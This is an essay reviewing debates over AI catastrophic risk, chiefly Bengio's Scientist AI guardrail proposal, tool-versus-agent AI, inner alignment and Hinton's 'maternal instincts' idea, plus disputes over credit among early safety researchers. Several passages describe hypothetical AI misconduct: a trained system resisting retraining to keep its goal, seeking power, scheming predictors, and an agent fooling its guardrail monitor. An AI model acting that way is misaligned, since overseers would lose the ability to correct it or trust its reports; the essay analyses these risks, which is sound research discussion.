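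Bengio summarised both sides and took a position between them. He wasn't sure that people could solve the problem of misaligned values, though he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell was not. He also worried that one greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system even if good safeguards existed.

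Pace had "major respect" for everyone involved and particularly praised Bengio's facilitation. Other readers were frustrated, mainly with LeCun and Zador. One recognised a pattern from earlier conversations about AI safety, in which an advocate says that AI might destroy us without the right safeguards and a skeptic replies that nobody would build it without them. This reader thought both sides wanted safeguards but disagreed about whether people would work them out in the normal course of developing the technology. Another reader matched LeCun's suggestions to existing research programmes, such as limiting a system's tasks, isolating it from the outside world and keeping it correctable, but said that all of these are much harder than they look and that LeCun was discouraging people from working on them.

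The harshest review came from a researcher who had spent that summer trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. More than a year later, the researcher called the debate "really, really confused" and would not have used it to introduce anyone to the subject. The researcher thought the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy in a given environment when the system's goals are uncertain. Nobody in the thread, including Russell, had put the question that way.

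That review undermines the complaint that LeCun was reopening a settled debate. If specialists were still working out how to state the claim in 2019, he had no finished theory to consult. One commenter also pointed out that the movement around Yudkowsky had developed separately from AI research, and that many AI researchers found the ideas it had settled on incomprehensible or misguided. A researcher who never read LessWrong could not easily find out which objections its members had already discussed.

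One reader, who called Bengio "definitely not in the LW bubble", thought he had made good points throughout the discussion, but that some of Russell's early jokes could easily have derailed it.

### The climate example and inner alignment

LessWrong readers who welcomed Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023 also looked for gaps in it. One wrote that Bengio concentrated on outer alignment (specifying the right goal) and seemed to ignore inner alignment (ensuring that the trained system adopts that goal). The reader mainly cited the example of an AI that wipes people out when asked to fix climate change.

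The reader took the example to mean that the AI does this because it doesn't know the limits the person left unstated. The reader thought language models had made that kind of failure less likely, since they are often good at working out what people mean. A system might know that the user wants everybody to survive and still kill them, because training had left it with some other goal. Better instructions, or more information about human values, would help a system that has misunderstood its task, but not one that understands the task and pursues a different goal.

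The reader disagreed with Bengio about rewards for a similar reason. Bengio had discussed wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, much as a person might take a drug. The reader thought training would probably produce a system with a goal other than maximizing reward. Once that system understood its situation, it would have a reason to prevent further training from changing that goal.

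Part of this dispute was about vocabulary. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people also pursue pleasure in ways that produce none. Alignment researchers usually call this an inner failure, because people want something other than what evolution selected for. Bengio treated it as an outer failure, in which the brain's signals of pleasure and pain poorly specify what evolution was selecting for. The reader acknowledged that some alignment researchers see it Bengio's way. A newcomer may therefore have noticed the problem but classified it differently.

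Bengio's team later addressed the omission in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which they also posted on LessWrong. The paper discusses goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization separately. Misgeneralization happens when a system behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a goal that leads it to behave differently once people start using it. The paper adds that this can happen even if the designers specify their goals perfectly. That is essentially the point the LessWrong reader had found missing in 2023, although nothing shows that the comment prompted the change.

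### Tool AI before Bengio

People found Bengio's proposed solution much more familiar than his account of the danger. On 7 May 2023 he suggested building "AI scientists", which would form theories about the world and answer questions but would not act. He argued that if such systems could provide most of the benefits of AI, people could avoid the alignment problem altogether. Governments could then ban powerful autonomous systems, which he called "executives", unless someone proved them safe.

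One LessWrong commenter found this very encouraging and said Bengio seemed to be "where Holden was at 10 years ago", referring to Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, while running GiveWell, Karnofsky had criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but leaves the driving to a person. He thought developers could probably build much more powerful AI the same way, so that people would see each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it.

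Yudkowsky replied that the comparison doesn't carry over to powerful systems. A driver knows what makes a route good and can easily check one. A system that recommends ways to cure a disease has to search an enormous number of plans and choose a few to show, so it needs a standard for what makes a plan good. If it is much more intelligent than its users, they may not notice a disastrous side effect before they carry out the plan. Its designers would therefore still face much of the alignment problem.

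Critics also expect tools to become agents, for several reasons. People can make more money from a system that does the work than from one that only advises. It is also easy to turn an adviser into an agent by automatically carrying out each step it recommends, reporting the result and asking for the next step. A system might also learn during training to plan and pursue goals internally because doing so improves its answers, even though nobody asked for an agent. Alignment researchers call this mesa-optimization.

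Another commenter in the 2023 thread couldn't tell whether Bengio expected his AI scientist to be safe because it couldn't act or because it had no wish to cause harm. The distinction matters because if safety depends on the system being unable to act, any user can remove that protection by following its advice. Bengio has to show that training won't create any motives if safety depends on their absence.

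The commenter who mentioned Karnofsky hoped the arguments that had persuaded Karnofsky would also show Bengio his mistakes. But another commenter thought the idea was sound. This commenter compared an AI that works only with symbols, and can't tell which of them refer to itself and its surroundings, to a chess program. It may be superhumanly good at its task without having any goals in the world. Bengio had returned to a debate about tool AI that LessWrong users still hadn't settled 11 years after Karnofsky's criticism.

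One LessWrong user annotated Bengio's proposal section by section. The user grouped it with tool AI and oracle AI, an older name for systems that only answer questions, and said that people with bad ethics could still use any of these to do great harm. Bengio wanted AI to do the science while people decided what to do with it. The annotator thought people were increasingly unfit to make those decisions, and that any safe path would have to turn ethics into a science and hand it to AI as well. The annotator added that a system with superhuman ethics might as well be an agent. The annotator also noted that OpenAI and the company Conjecture had similar plans, but intended to use limited systems only until they had worked out alignment, and then replace them.

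Bengio had written in the proposal that it would leave the political problem unsolved and that ill-intentioned people could still build dangerous systems, so the annotator was asking him to solve something he had set aside. One reply rightly pointed out that preventing accidents and preventing misuse are different problems, and that solving the first would still be worthwhile. Handing ethical decisions to a machine also looks much riskier than leaving them with people, since nobody knows how to check whether the machine's ethics are good.

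### Bengio's use of earlier work

Bengio was familiar with earlier work on the problem. In the rogue AI post he cited several people who had worked on it before him, including Bostrom, Russell, Hendrycks, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then known for his work at the Future of Humanity Institute. Krueger had commented on the draft. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he had known about the risk of losing control for more than a decade and that Krueger, then a student, had introduced him to these ideas.

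Bengio also argued his case on LessWrong, where he thanked a user for summarising his views and corrected a significant error. The summary gave his estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%, but that range was for superhuman AI. He got it from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

In another comment, he addressed the main objection to tool AI, that a very capable system must end up with preferences about the world. He was "not convinced at all." He asked readers to consider an AI trained only to model the world as well as possible. It runs no experiments, but reasons about the data it has and assigns probabilities to the theories that might explain them. In his view, agency and rewards make a system prefer some states of the world to others, and this one would have neither. His opponents would have to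 explain how such a system could acquire preferences by accident, and some of them later tried.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio developed the proposal into what he now calls Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero to build it. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) covered the launch on 3 June 2025.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's team describe a system in which a world model generates theories that explain the available data and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The method is Bayesian, so the system gives each theory a probability based on the data. To find the probability of an answer, it averages the probabilities that the theories give to that answer, weighting each theory by its own probability.

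The averaging makes the system cautious. Suppose an ordinary AI agent proposes an action, and Scientist AI has two theories about what would happen. One has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, while the other has a probability of 10% and implies a 20% chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Scientist AI would estimate it at 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the operators had set the limit at 1%, it would block the action. Bengio's team want to use the system as a guardrail around less trustworthy agents, as well as for research.

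They also try to keep the system from developing goals. Its training objective doesn't depend on what its answers cause in the world. Its operators can ask about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist, so that it can't make a prediction about, say, an election come true by announcing it. The training problem has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and make it safer. The team think that current systems tend to become less safe with more computing power. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. They hope to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

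A critic who replied to the 2025 paper on LessWrong liked its general direction but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The same chess program is a classifier if people read its ratings of moves and a player if someone makes the moves it rates highest. The critic also expected a sufficiently powerful system to form hypotheses about itself. Finally, several world models might fit the data equally well but give different answers to questions nobody can check, so the system could choose among them and people wouldn't know whether it was doing so.

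A member of the team replied, noting that the paper reflected Bengio's views more than their own. They argued that training methods lie on a spectrum. One end is a system that takes many actions a second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. Such a system would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Current language models trained with reinforcement learning are some distance from that end. The other end is systems whose training depends directly on their outputs and hardly at all on the effects of those outputs. This defence is better than the paper's sharp distinction, but it supports only the claim that Scientist AI would be less likely to become an agent.

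Another LessWrong user listed many objections and called the idea the latest in "a long line of 'oracle AI' ideas", none of which had worked out especially well. Some objections were about features that Karnofsky's suggestion never had. For example, predictions about a world without the AI may be wrong about the actual world, where the AI uses electricity and chips and people act on its answers. An agent cleverer than the guardrail might also fool it about the purpose of the agent's actions. And developers may be unable to tell whether training has reached the best solution or one nearly as good.

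A third critic was sure that Bengio had already heard the objections from other people in AI safety. This critic wrote that if someone asked the system how to cure cancer, its answer might include building an agent to do it. The critic also thought the system would be a poor scientist, because data alone can't show whether one thing causes another, and a researcher often has to intervene to find out. A commenter replied that useful assumptions about causes are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede their effects and that people are usually right when they write that one thing caused another. The critic answered that this would produce an index of existing human knowledge instead of a scientist.

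The objection about cancer repeats the tool AI dispute, but the other objections show that Bengio had changed the proposal enough to need new criticism.

He has also taken up a problem from the safety field itself, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano and others set out in 2021. The problem is how to get an AI to report what it knows. In one example, a system guarding a diamond knows that a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. If training rewarded the system for answers that people would accept, it may say the diamond is safe when asked, because a person watching the camera feed would believe that.

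In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that Scientist AI needs only a partial solution to this problem. The system might withhold knowledge, he said, but people could trust its high-confidence answers. He added that predictors that are secretly agents make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

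MIRI's staff use a similar argument to reach a pessimistic conclusion. Duncan Sabien, defending Yudkowsky, had said that the great majority of possible systems with enough ability don't care about people. In both cases, counting the possible systems isn't enough, because training doesn't pick one at random. If scheming predictors score better in training, their rarity among all possible predictors hardly matters. One of the LessWrong critics had raised this worry about selecting systems for accuracy.

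### From predictor to agent

By January 2026, Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" and he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026). He admitted that few researchers concerned with catastrophic risk shared this confidence.

In his interview with Wiblin three months later, Bengio said the same honest predictor could become a capable agent and stay safe. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would choose among actions according to those estimates. Bengio said he had previously put too much emphasis on systems without agency, and accepted that people want agents and are building them.

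Bengio now agrees with the old critics of tool AI that people will want agents and that a good predictor is only a short step from being one. In 2025, his team had described almost the same step as a form of misuse, in which someone keeps asking Scientist AI what to do next and feeds it the results. Bengio and the critics still disagree about whether the resulting agent would be safe. Bengio thinks it would be, because he can reuse the mathematics he developed for the predictor.

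The climate example shows why this is hard. Suppose the user's goal is to fix the climate and the safety goal is that nobody dies. The plan to release a deadly virus would score close to zero, but a virus that made everyone infertile might pass. Somebody still has to specify the safety goal, which is the outer alignment problem that Bengio started with in 2023. An honest predictor would help, since its operators could also ask whether people would regard the outcome as a disaster. But an agent that searches a huge number of plans will tend to find the ones whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

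Wiblin said critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late because the leading systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Wiblin himself was a little skeptical of Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, because companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio thought the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics yet, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had.

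On timing, Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that the research will succeed. He also said that his guarantee would only stop an AI from doing something terrible of its own accord. People could still use the AI to seize power, or deliberately remove its safeguards.

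### Simplified versions of the argument

In May 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that Bengio's post on rogue AI had left out an important step. The commenter wrote that even if someone built a superhuman system with dangerous goals, humanity would by then have powerful AI systems of its own, and the rogue system would have to defeat those too in order to threaten everyone.

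The commenter suggested several ways to repair the argument. Alignment might be so hard that nobody has a trustworthy AI to defend them. Destroying the world might also be easier than protecting it. If destruction takes an AI with an IQ of 200 and protection takes an IQ of 300, the attackers get a long head start. Or careful companies might hold back from building the most powerful systems while a careless one goes ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument included a separate step about whether rogue AI would lead to catastrophe.

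This omission is evidence of simplification, and it could matter because the commenter had found that AI skeptics often ask about this step. But the commenter also thought Bengio might have left the answer out because it seemed too obvious. Bengio did know about the issue. In the 2019 thread, LeCun had raised a similar objection, saying that a specialised defensive machine would always beat a rogue one, and Bengio had replied to him and Russell by summarising the worry that defensive robots could be misaligned too.

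Hinton's usual argument, that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, is much shorter. It doesn't explain why a superintelligent system's goals would differ from ours, the question alignment researchers have spent most of their time on. A skeptic can reasonably reply that a machine might be far more intelligent than its owner and have no interest in controlling anyone, which is roughly what LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019.

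Hinton had an answer to this in a May 2023 talk, where he argued that AI systems would learn to seek control because it helps with almost any goal. Russell makes the same argument with his example of a robot fetching coffee. Hinton's one-line version is therefore a summary of this familiar argument, not a different one, although people who hear only the summary may think he has no reasoning to support it.

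### Maternal instincts

At a conference in August 2025, Hinton not only warned about AI but also suggested that the best way to protect humanity would be to make it behave like a mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He explained the idea more fully later that year in a TMTPost interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

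Hinton said there that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. It took a lot of evolution to make this work. A mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really cares about it. Hinton thinks people should stop seeing themselves as the bosses of superintelligent AI and accept that "we are the babies". He said that if an AI mother went rogue, only other AI mothers could restrain her. He had held this view for only a few months.

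When the interviewer suggested that such an AI might rewrite its own code, Hinton replied that most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts even if they could, because they know their children would suffer. Long-time safety researchers have used the same reasoning for years: a system that cares about something has a reason not to change what it cares about or let anyone else change it. But they usually present this as bad news, because a first attempt that goes slightly wrong could be permanent, whereas Hinton was describing an attempt that had gone right.

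The idea of copying human social feelings wasn't new either. By 2023, alignment researchers were already discussing a long series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum that described two routes to safety for AI resembling the brain. On one route, designers decide what the system should want and then try to make it want that. On the other, they give it something like human social instincts. The series warned against assuming that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough, and tried to work out how the brain produces such instincts, a technical question that Hinton mostly skips.

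Detailed responses from well-known safety researchers to Hinton's proposal about maternal instincts are hard to find. The named critics mostly come from outside the field. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have. A machine might only simulate caring, and might stop once its incentives changed. The site also reports that Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher and old friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

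Thagard's objection is weaker than it sounds. People threatened by a superintelligent system would care how reliably it protected them, and a machine could in principle protect them reliably without hormones. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, with or without feelings.

On LessWrong, the most direct criticism came from a mother of two who described herself as an outsider to the field. She wrote that maternal instinct is powerful but doesn't last forever, that exhaustion can overwhelm it, and that some mothers disguise domination as care. She wanted researchers to think about how relationships survive mistakes, and suggested that people are the parents here because they made the technology.

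Several people who replied to her were closer to the usual alignment view. One agreed that calling maternal instinct a solution was "a failure to think the next thought", but would have felt much better about humanity's chances if anyone knew how to do what Hinton suggested. Another thought that an AI with a healthy mother's attitude might not be a terrible outcome, but that designers would have to be very precise to avoid creating a smothering or narcissistic parent, and that even success would leave humanity in permanent infancy. A third argued that the exhaustion was irrelevant, since nobody would have to build an AI that got tired. This commenter doubted, though, that mothers really pursue what their babies want, and suggested that they may be shaping the child into someone they prefer. One commenter, playing devil's advocate, said that house cats had already aligned a far more intelligent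 species by exploiting its maternal instincts.

Most of these replies treat Hinton's idea as a goal without a method. That seems right, and it explains why people who had worked on the problem for years might have seen little to respond to. Hinton described what a safe superintelligence would want, in terms anyone can understand, but not how to build one that wants it, which was the problem they were already working on.

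### Little sign of displacement

Long-time safety researchers have made hardly any public complaints that the pioneers' version of the argument made it harder to publish, raise money or get attention for their own. If it were displacing the older version, some of them would probably have complained. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book a month after Hinton's conference remarks. It presented MIRI's argument to a general audience and carried a line of praise from Bengio. How far the press now credits Hinton with ideas he took from others is a separate question.

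Funding has not obviously moved away from the older groups either. LawZero's $35 million is almost six times what MIRI sought in its 2025 fundraiser, so Bengio's name probably helps a great deal. But according to Goldman, LawZero's backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which both funded AI safety long before Bengio got involved. Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky helped create, is now funding an idea related to the one Yudkowsky told him wouldn't work, though much more developed.

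Bengio's optimism is a more plausible threat to the older message. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent the accident. Researchers who think alignment is nowhere near solved could reasonably worry when Fortune announces in a headline that he has found a fix. Many people read only headlines and would miss the article's report that most of his colleagues on the issue disagreed.

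Bengio and Hinton also don't share a version of the argument that could replace the original. Bengio wants the core of a safe system to have no desires. Hinton wants a system that desires our welfare more than anything else, and such a system would need to act in the world constantly, as mothers do. But Hinton told TMTPost that AI agents are much more worrying than systems that only make suggestions, which seems to support Bengio's plan more than his own.

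## Credit, lost years and who was early

People who had warned about AI for years could have several grievances when Hinton and Bengio joined them. They might feel that the two men were getting credit for a warning others had given first, or that the two men's delay had wasted years the world needed. Speaking up might have damaged their careers, while the famous scientists risked little. Or they might think that histories of the subject misrepresent what they said and did.

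These complaints need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because they all start from the fact that somebody else gave the warning earlier. An apology for one may also do nothing about the others. If Hinton thanked every early researcher by name, the credit would be fairer, but that would not make up for the lost years.

### Krueger on lost time and careers

David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, the risk of extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He said this had set back critical public conversations about the risk by years. He did not complain about credit. He mentioned Hinton and Bengio only as people he had learned from and as signers of the extinction statement, so his complaint was about the profession as a whole.

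Krueger called 2023 a watershed because of that statement. But he added that AI companies became extremely powerful at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and that this made the technology harder to regulate. He also told the committee that superintelligence is about five years away if nobody intervenes, and that the international effort needed to prevent it will take time. By that forecast, a five-year delay is as long as the time left to act.

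An earlier warning might not have worked. Hawking, Russell and Musk had spoken out by the end of 2014, but governments did very little. A warning from Hinton in 2018 might have made headlines for a few days and then been forgotten, because the public had not yet used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

The delay probably harmed research more than it harmed politics, because a professor with a large laboratory can move students and grants to a new problem without waiting for politicians to care about it.

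There is less evidence about careers. Krueger told the committee that researchers were afraid, but he named nobody who had lost a job or a grant, and he became a professor himself. He could still be right, because few researchers would have been punished if the taboo kept most of them quiet. Surveys offer some indirect support. A co-founder of AI Impacts recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in its first survey of experts, in 2016, the median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Bengio later guessed, half joking, that only about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to the question. If both figures are roughly right, many researchers saw a real chance of catastrophe and said nothing about it in public.

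Fear for their careers would explain this, but so would indifference. The strangers in *Diary of a Doomer* who politely changed the subject when Krueger mentioned extinction don't sound afraid of losing their jobs.

Some early advocates also did very well. Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, met several of them at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and thought they were making a bad bet with their careers. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writes that he was wrong. Chris Olah, then at Google, later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then writing a philosophy PhD, is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. One person who replied to Matthews pointed out that much of the field's work had relied on people who accepted lower pay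 or less glamorous jobs, but conceded that some of those jobs had become well paid and glamorous.

### Why Bengio took so long

Bengio has answered the complaint about lost time in more detail than Hinton has. In his August 2023 essay, he writes that he hadn't fully digested what the arguments in Russell's book meant for him emotionally and for his career. He still thought AI research was doing more good than harm, and that a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would be enough. He was glad some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

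He had a better reason for waiting than the belief that human-level AI was far off. He and his colleagues imagined that anything so distant would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Safety research on the wrong kind of machine might indeed have been wasted. But this defence fits badly with his own work. By early 2023 he had spent more than two years on a training method that he thought might supply what deep learning lacked, so he had reason to suspect that human-level AI would resemble the systems in his own laboratory.

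In his memoir, Krueger also complains that colleagues dismissed the problem as too distant, even though solving it might take major research breakthroughs or a highly coordinated international response. Bengio's old forecast of decades to centuries was reassuring only if solving alignment would take much less time than that, and he now says nobody knows how to do that.

Bengio was blunter about himself in an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Lovely reports that Bengio recalled Krueger being very concerned about these questions as his student, and said, "I didn't really pay too much attention to this." He had assumed the danger was remote, the benefits would come first, and there was little anyone could do. If someone had asked him five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people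 would be dangerous, he might have answered that researchers would just build them to do what people want. He added that, like many people, he hadn't wanted "to look in places that were not comfortable."

Bengio admits that he got the timing wrong and that he refused to look at the danger. The wrong forecast is easier to forgive, because almost everyone in the field made the same mistake. Few of them, however, had a student who kept raising the subject, as Bengio had. One fault probably contributed to the other, since people rarely check a forecast very hard when it lets them carry on with work they love. Bengio writes in his essay that accepting the danger means questioning the value of one's own work, so people brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, and it took him a month or two to be impressed.

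The delay also had a downside that Krueger didn't mention to the committee. During those years, Bengio's research on attention, a method that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, led to the transformers behind today's chatbots. That work came before Russell's book, so reading the book sooner wouldn't have prevented it. Listening to Krueger might have given Bengio second thoughts, but one student probably couldn't have talked him out of a promising idea.

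Bengio's essay uses a story about the atomic bomb to separate caution in making scientific claims from caution in making decisions, a distinction he credits to Allan Dafoe. As Leo Szilárd remembered it, in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which he put at about 10%, while Szilárd thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Until 2023, Bengio had played down the risks of AI, as Fermi did with the chain reaction.

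Bengio has been fairly generous with credit. He told Lovely that other communities had been thinking about the risk for at least fifteen years before he came across it, and he named Krueger and Russell. He also thanks Krueger in his essay. He is less kind there to the most pessimistic early advocates, writing that neither certainty of doom nor ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is compatible with an open mind. Krueger remembers Bengio blaming science fiction for the alarm in 2014, so the criticism of ridicule also applies to Bengio's own earlier view.

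### Resentment from outside the safety field

In the week Hinton resigned, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner* that his concerns made sense but would have been more effective several years earlier, "when other researchers who didn't have retirement to fall back on" were raising the alarm.

Olson then raised the question of credit, citing Meredith Whittaker, a former Google research manager who runs the messaging app Signal. Whittaker had spent thousands of dollars on lawyers after helping to organise a staff walkout in 2018, and she resented the glowing portraits of Hinton when people with much less power had taken personal risks. Olson also cited Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who lost their jobs at Google after writing a paper on the risks of large language models. These losses are much better documented than any Krueger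 described to the committee.

But Olson, writing from outside the safety field, treated Gebru and Mitchell as having rung "the same alarm bells" as Hinton, although they had been warning about different harms. If Hinton had spoken up in 2020 about the danger that concerned him most, he might not have helped their cause, and might even have drawn attention away from it. Olson's point about courage is stronger, because Hinton could have defended two colleagues' right to publish without agreeing that they had picked the most important risk.

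Whittaker was harsher in Fast Company, where she said she was disappointed by Hinton's "autumn-years redemption tour" because he hadn't really shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks much earlier in their careers. Other outlets compared how the press treated men and women. Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, contrasted the praise for Hinton with the harassment that women had faced for warning about AI years before. Rolling Stone India likewise compared Hinton's front-page coverage in the New York Times with Gebru's earlier warnings.

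It is very hard to find a long-time safety researcher saying anything similar. In the *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* thread, people wanted to coordinate with Hinton. In his memoir, Krueger criticises how the pioneers behaved around 2014 but doesn't object to the attention they got later. People who say these researchers resented the pioneers' fame are mostly inferring it from how long the researchers had waited.

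Safety researchers had good reasons not to complain. Whittaker saw Hinton drawing attention away from the harms she cared about, while they saw him drawing attention to theirs. They had little to gain by attacking someone who had just won press attention for concerns they had struggled for years to publicize. Some may have kept quiet for that reason, so the public record could understate the resentment. Others may not have wanted the credit. A commenter on Matthews's post argued that effective altruism has such a toxic reputation in many places that some of its achievements are better off without its name on them.

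Olson quotes a reaction to Hinton's resignation from Catherine Olsson, who worked at the safety-focused company Anthropic. Olsson wrote that she often thought about when she would quit the company or leave AI entirely, and that she could already tell his resignation would influence her.

### Ngo's list of founders

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the most explicit ranking of who was early. Around the end of 2025, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him why he no longer thought public outreach was a valuable strategy. His answer, which he also posted on LessWrong, led to a long argument about where the field's best people had come from.

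Ngo divided them into four waves. The founders created the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015. He listed eleven: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Karnofsky, Hanson, Scott Alexander, Shane Legg, the researcher Carl Shulman, the computer engineer Wei Dai, Anna Salamon, Michael Vassar and Geoff Anders. Salamon and Vassar had both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Anders started a research group called Leverage. An "old guard" that included Christiano, Olah and Critch joined or supported the founders in the same period. The "safety scalers", among them Hendrycks and Ngo himself, arrived between about 2015 and 2020 as the field became more professional. He called everyone since then newcomers and named four he respects, including Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland.

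Ngo didn't mention Hinton and Bengio, though they would count as newcomers by date, and he didn't complain that they had taken anyone's credit. He was judging who thinks best about the problem, and he warned that his lists rested on fuzzy intuitions, gossip and other unreliable sources.

Surprisingly, Ngo doesn't count Russell or the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy among the founders. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* says Yampolskiy "literally coined the term" AI safety and was one of the first in his discipline to research it formally, though the university employs him and has an obvious interest in the claim. Ngo counted people who built a particular network of institutes and blogs, so a professor who worked on the problem outside that network could easily be missing.

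### Good or lucky

Ngo said he used to think early rationalists had been lucky to be so much more right than academics about AI progress. He now believes that they were good, and that a few people produce most of the valuable work, so he tries to reach the very best people without softening the message, rather than recruit large numbers. In his view, people who need a softer message or "social proof" (reassurance that respectable people already agree) are rarely the ones who can think clearly about the problem.

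Matthews's confession is good evidence for part of this. He dismissed AI risk in 2015 largely because so few people took it seriously. He reasoned that if it were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do. They issued one in 2023. Had he not waited for them, he could have been working on the subject for eight years by then.

The argument fits Bengio less well, since a chatbot persuaded him after a respected colleague's book had not. It doesn't fit Ngo perfectly either, since he admits that he needed a lot of social proof and was lucky to meet people who improved his thinking. If safety researchers had written only for people who need no reassurance, they might not have reached him.

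One reply attributed much of the early movement to "social contagion". The commenter knew of about a dozen people who had been at their college between 2017 and 2020 and now worked full-time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. That pattern suggests that friends persuaded each other rather than each working out the problem alone, and it moved the commenter somewhat towards seeing the early members as "lucky".

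The college example weakens the case that the dozen judged independently. It has much less bearing on Ngo's founders, because the students arrived years after them and the commenter conceded that an earlier group might have been better. Contagion explains how a belief spread, but not whether the people who started it had good reasons. The dozen may have been lucky enough to pick up a correct belief from their friends.

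A better reason to suspect luck is that people pick the winners afterwards. Plenty of small groups had strange ideas about the future in 2005, and one of them was likely to look brilliant by 2025 even if none had any special insight. A second success in another field would help to tell skill from luck. Another commenter offered one, saying that people who took AI seriously also tended to take COVID seriously in February 2020. But the same commenter noted that habitual pessimism would produce both results, much as some economists predict real recessions because they predict far more than occur.

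Others tried to compare the early people with later arrivals. Someone who had hosted about sixty people at eight retreats in 2022 and 2023 reported that only two of them clearly understood the main concepts of alignment. The host chose those concepts, mostly from the early researchers' own writing, so a newcomer with a good new approach could have failed the test. Another commenter disagreed, saying that much of Yudkowsky's worldview now looks wildly overconfident, and that a large number of decent researchers might achieve more than a handful of exceptional ones, especially on problems whose results are easy to check.

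Much of the disagreement was about what outreach is for. One commenter pointed out that Ngo was talking about recruiting researchers. Many of the replies were about voters and politicians. A senator who backs a treaty because Hinton frightened her doesn't need original ideas about alignment, so Hinton's interviews would be worth giving even if Ngo were completely right about researchers.

### Why no established scientist founded the field

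One participant in the same discussion asked why the job had fallen to "a bunch of kids/students". Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, had published an essay in 1993 on how to survive the arrival of superhuman intelligence, with many of the ideas that people still argue about. Yet nobody founded a field for another seven years, and Vinge apparently never joined the early mailing lists. Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, at first wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible and turned to safety only around 2000. Bostrom was worried early on but was still a doctoral student. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

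The participant had also become worried after reading one of Vinge's novels as a first-year student in 1994, but expected plenty of smarter people to work on AI safety and went into cryptography instead. If many others reasoned the same way, the field could have stayed empty even though a fair number of people thought it important.

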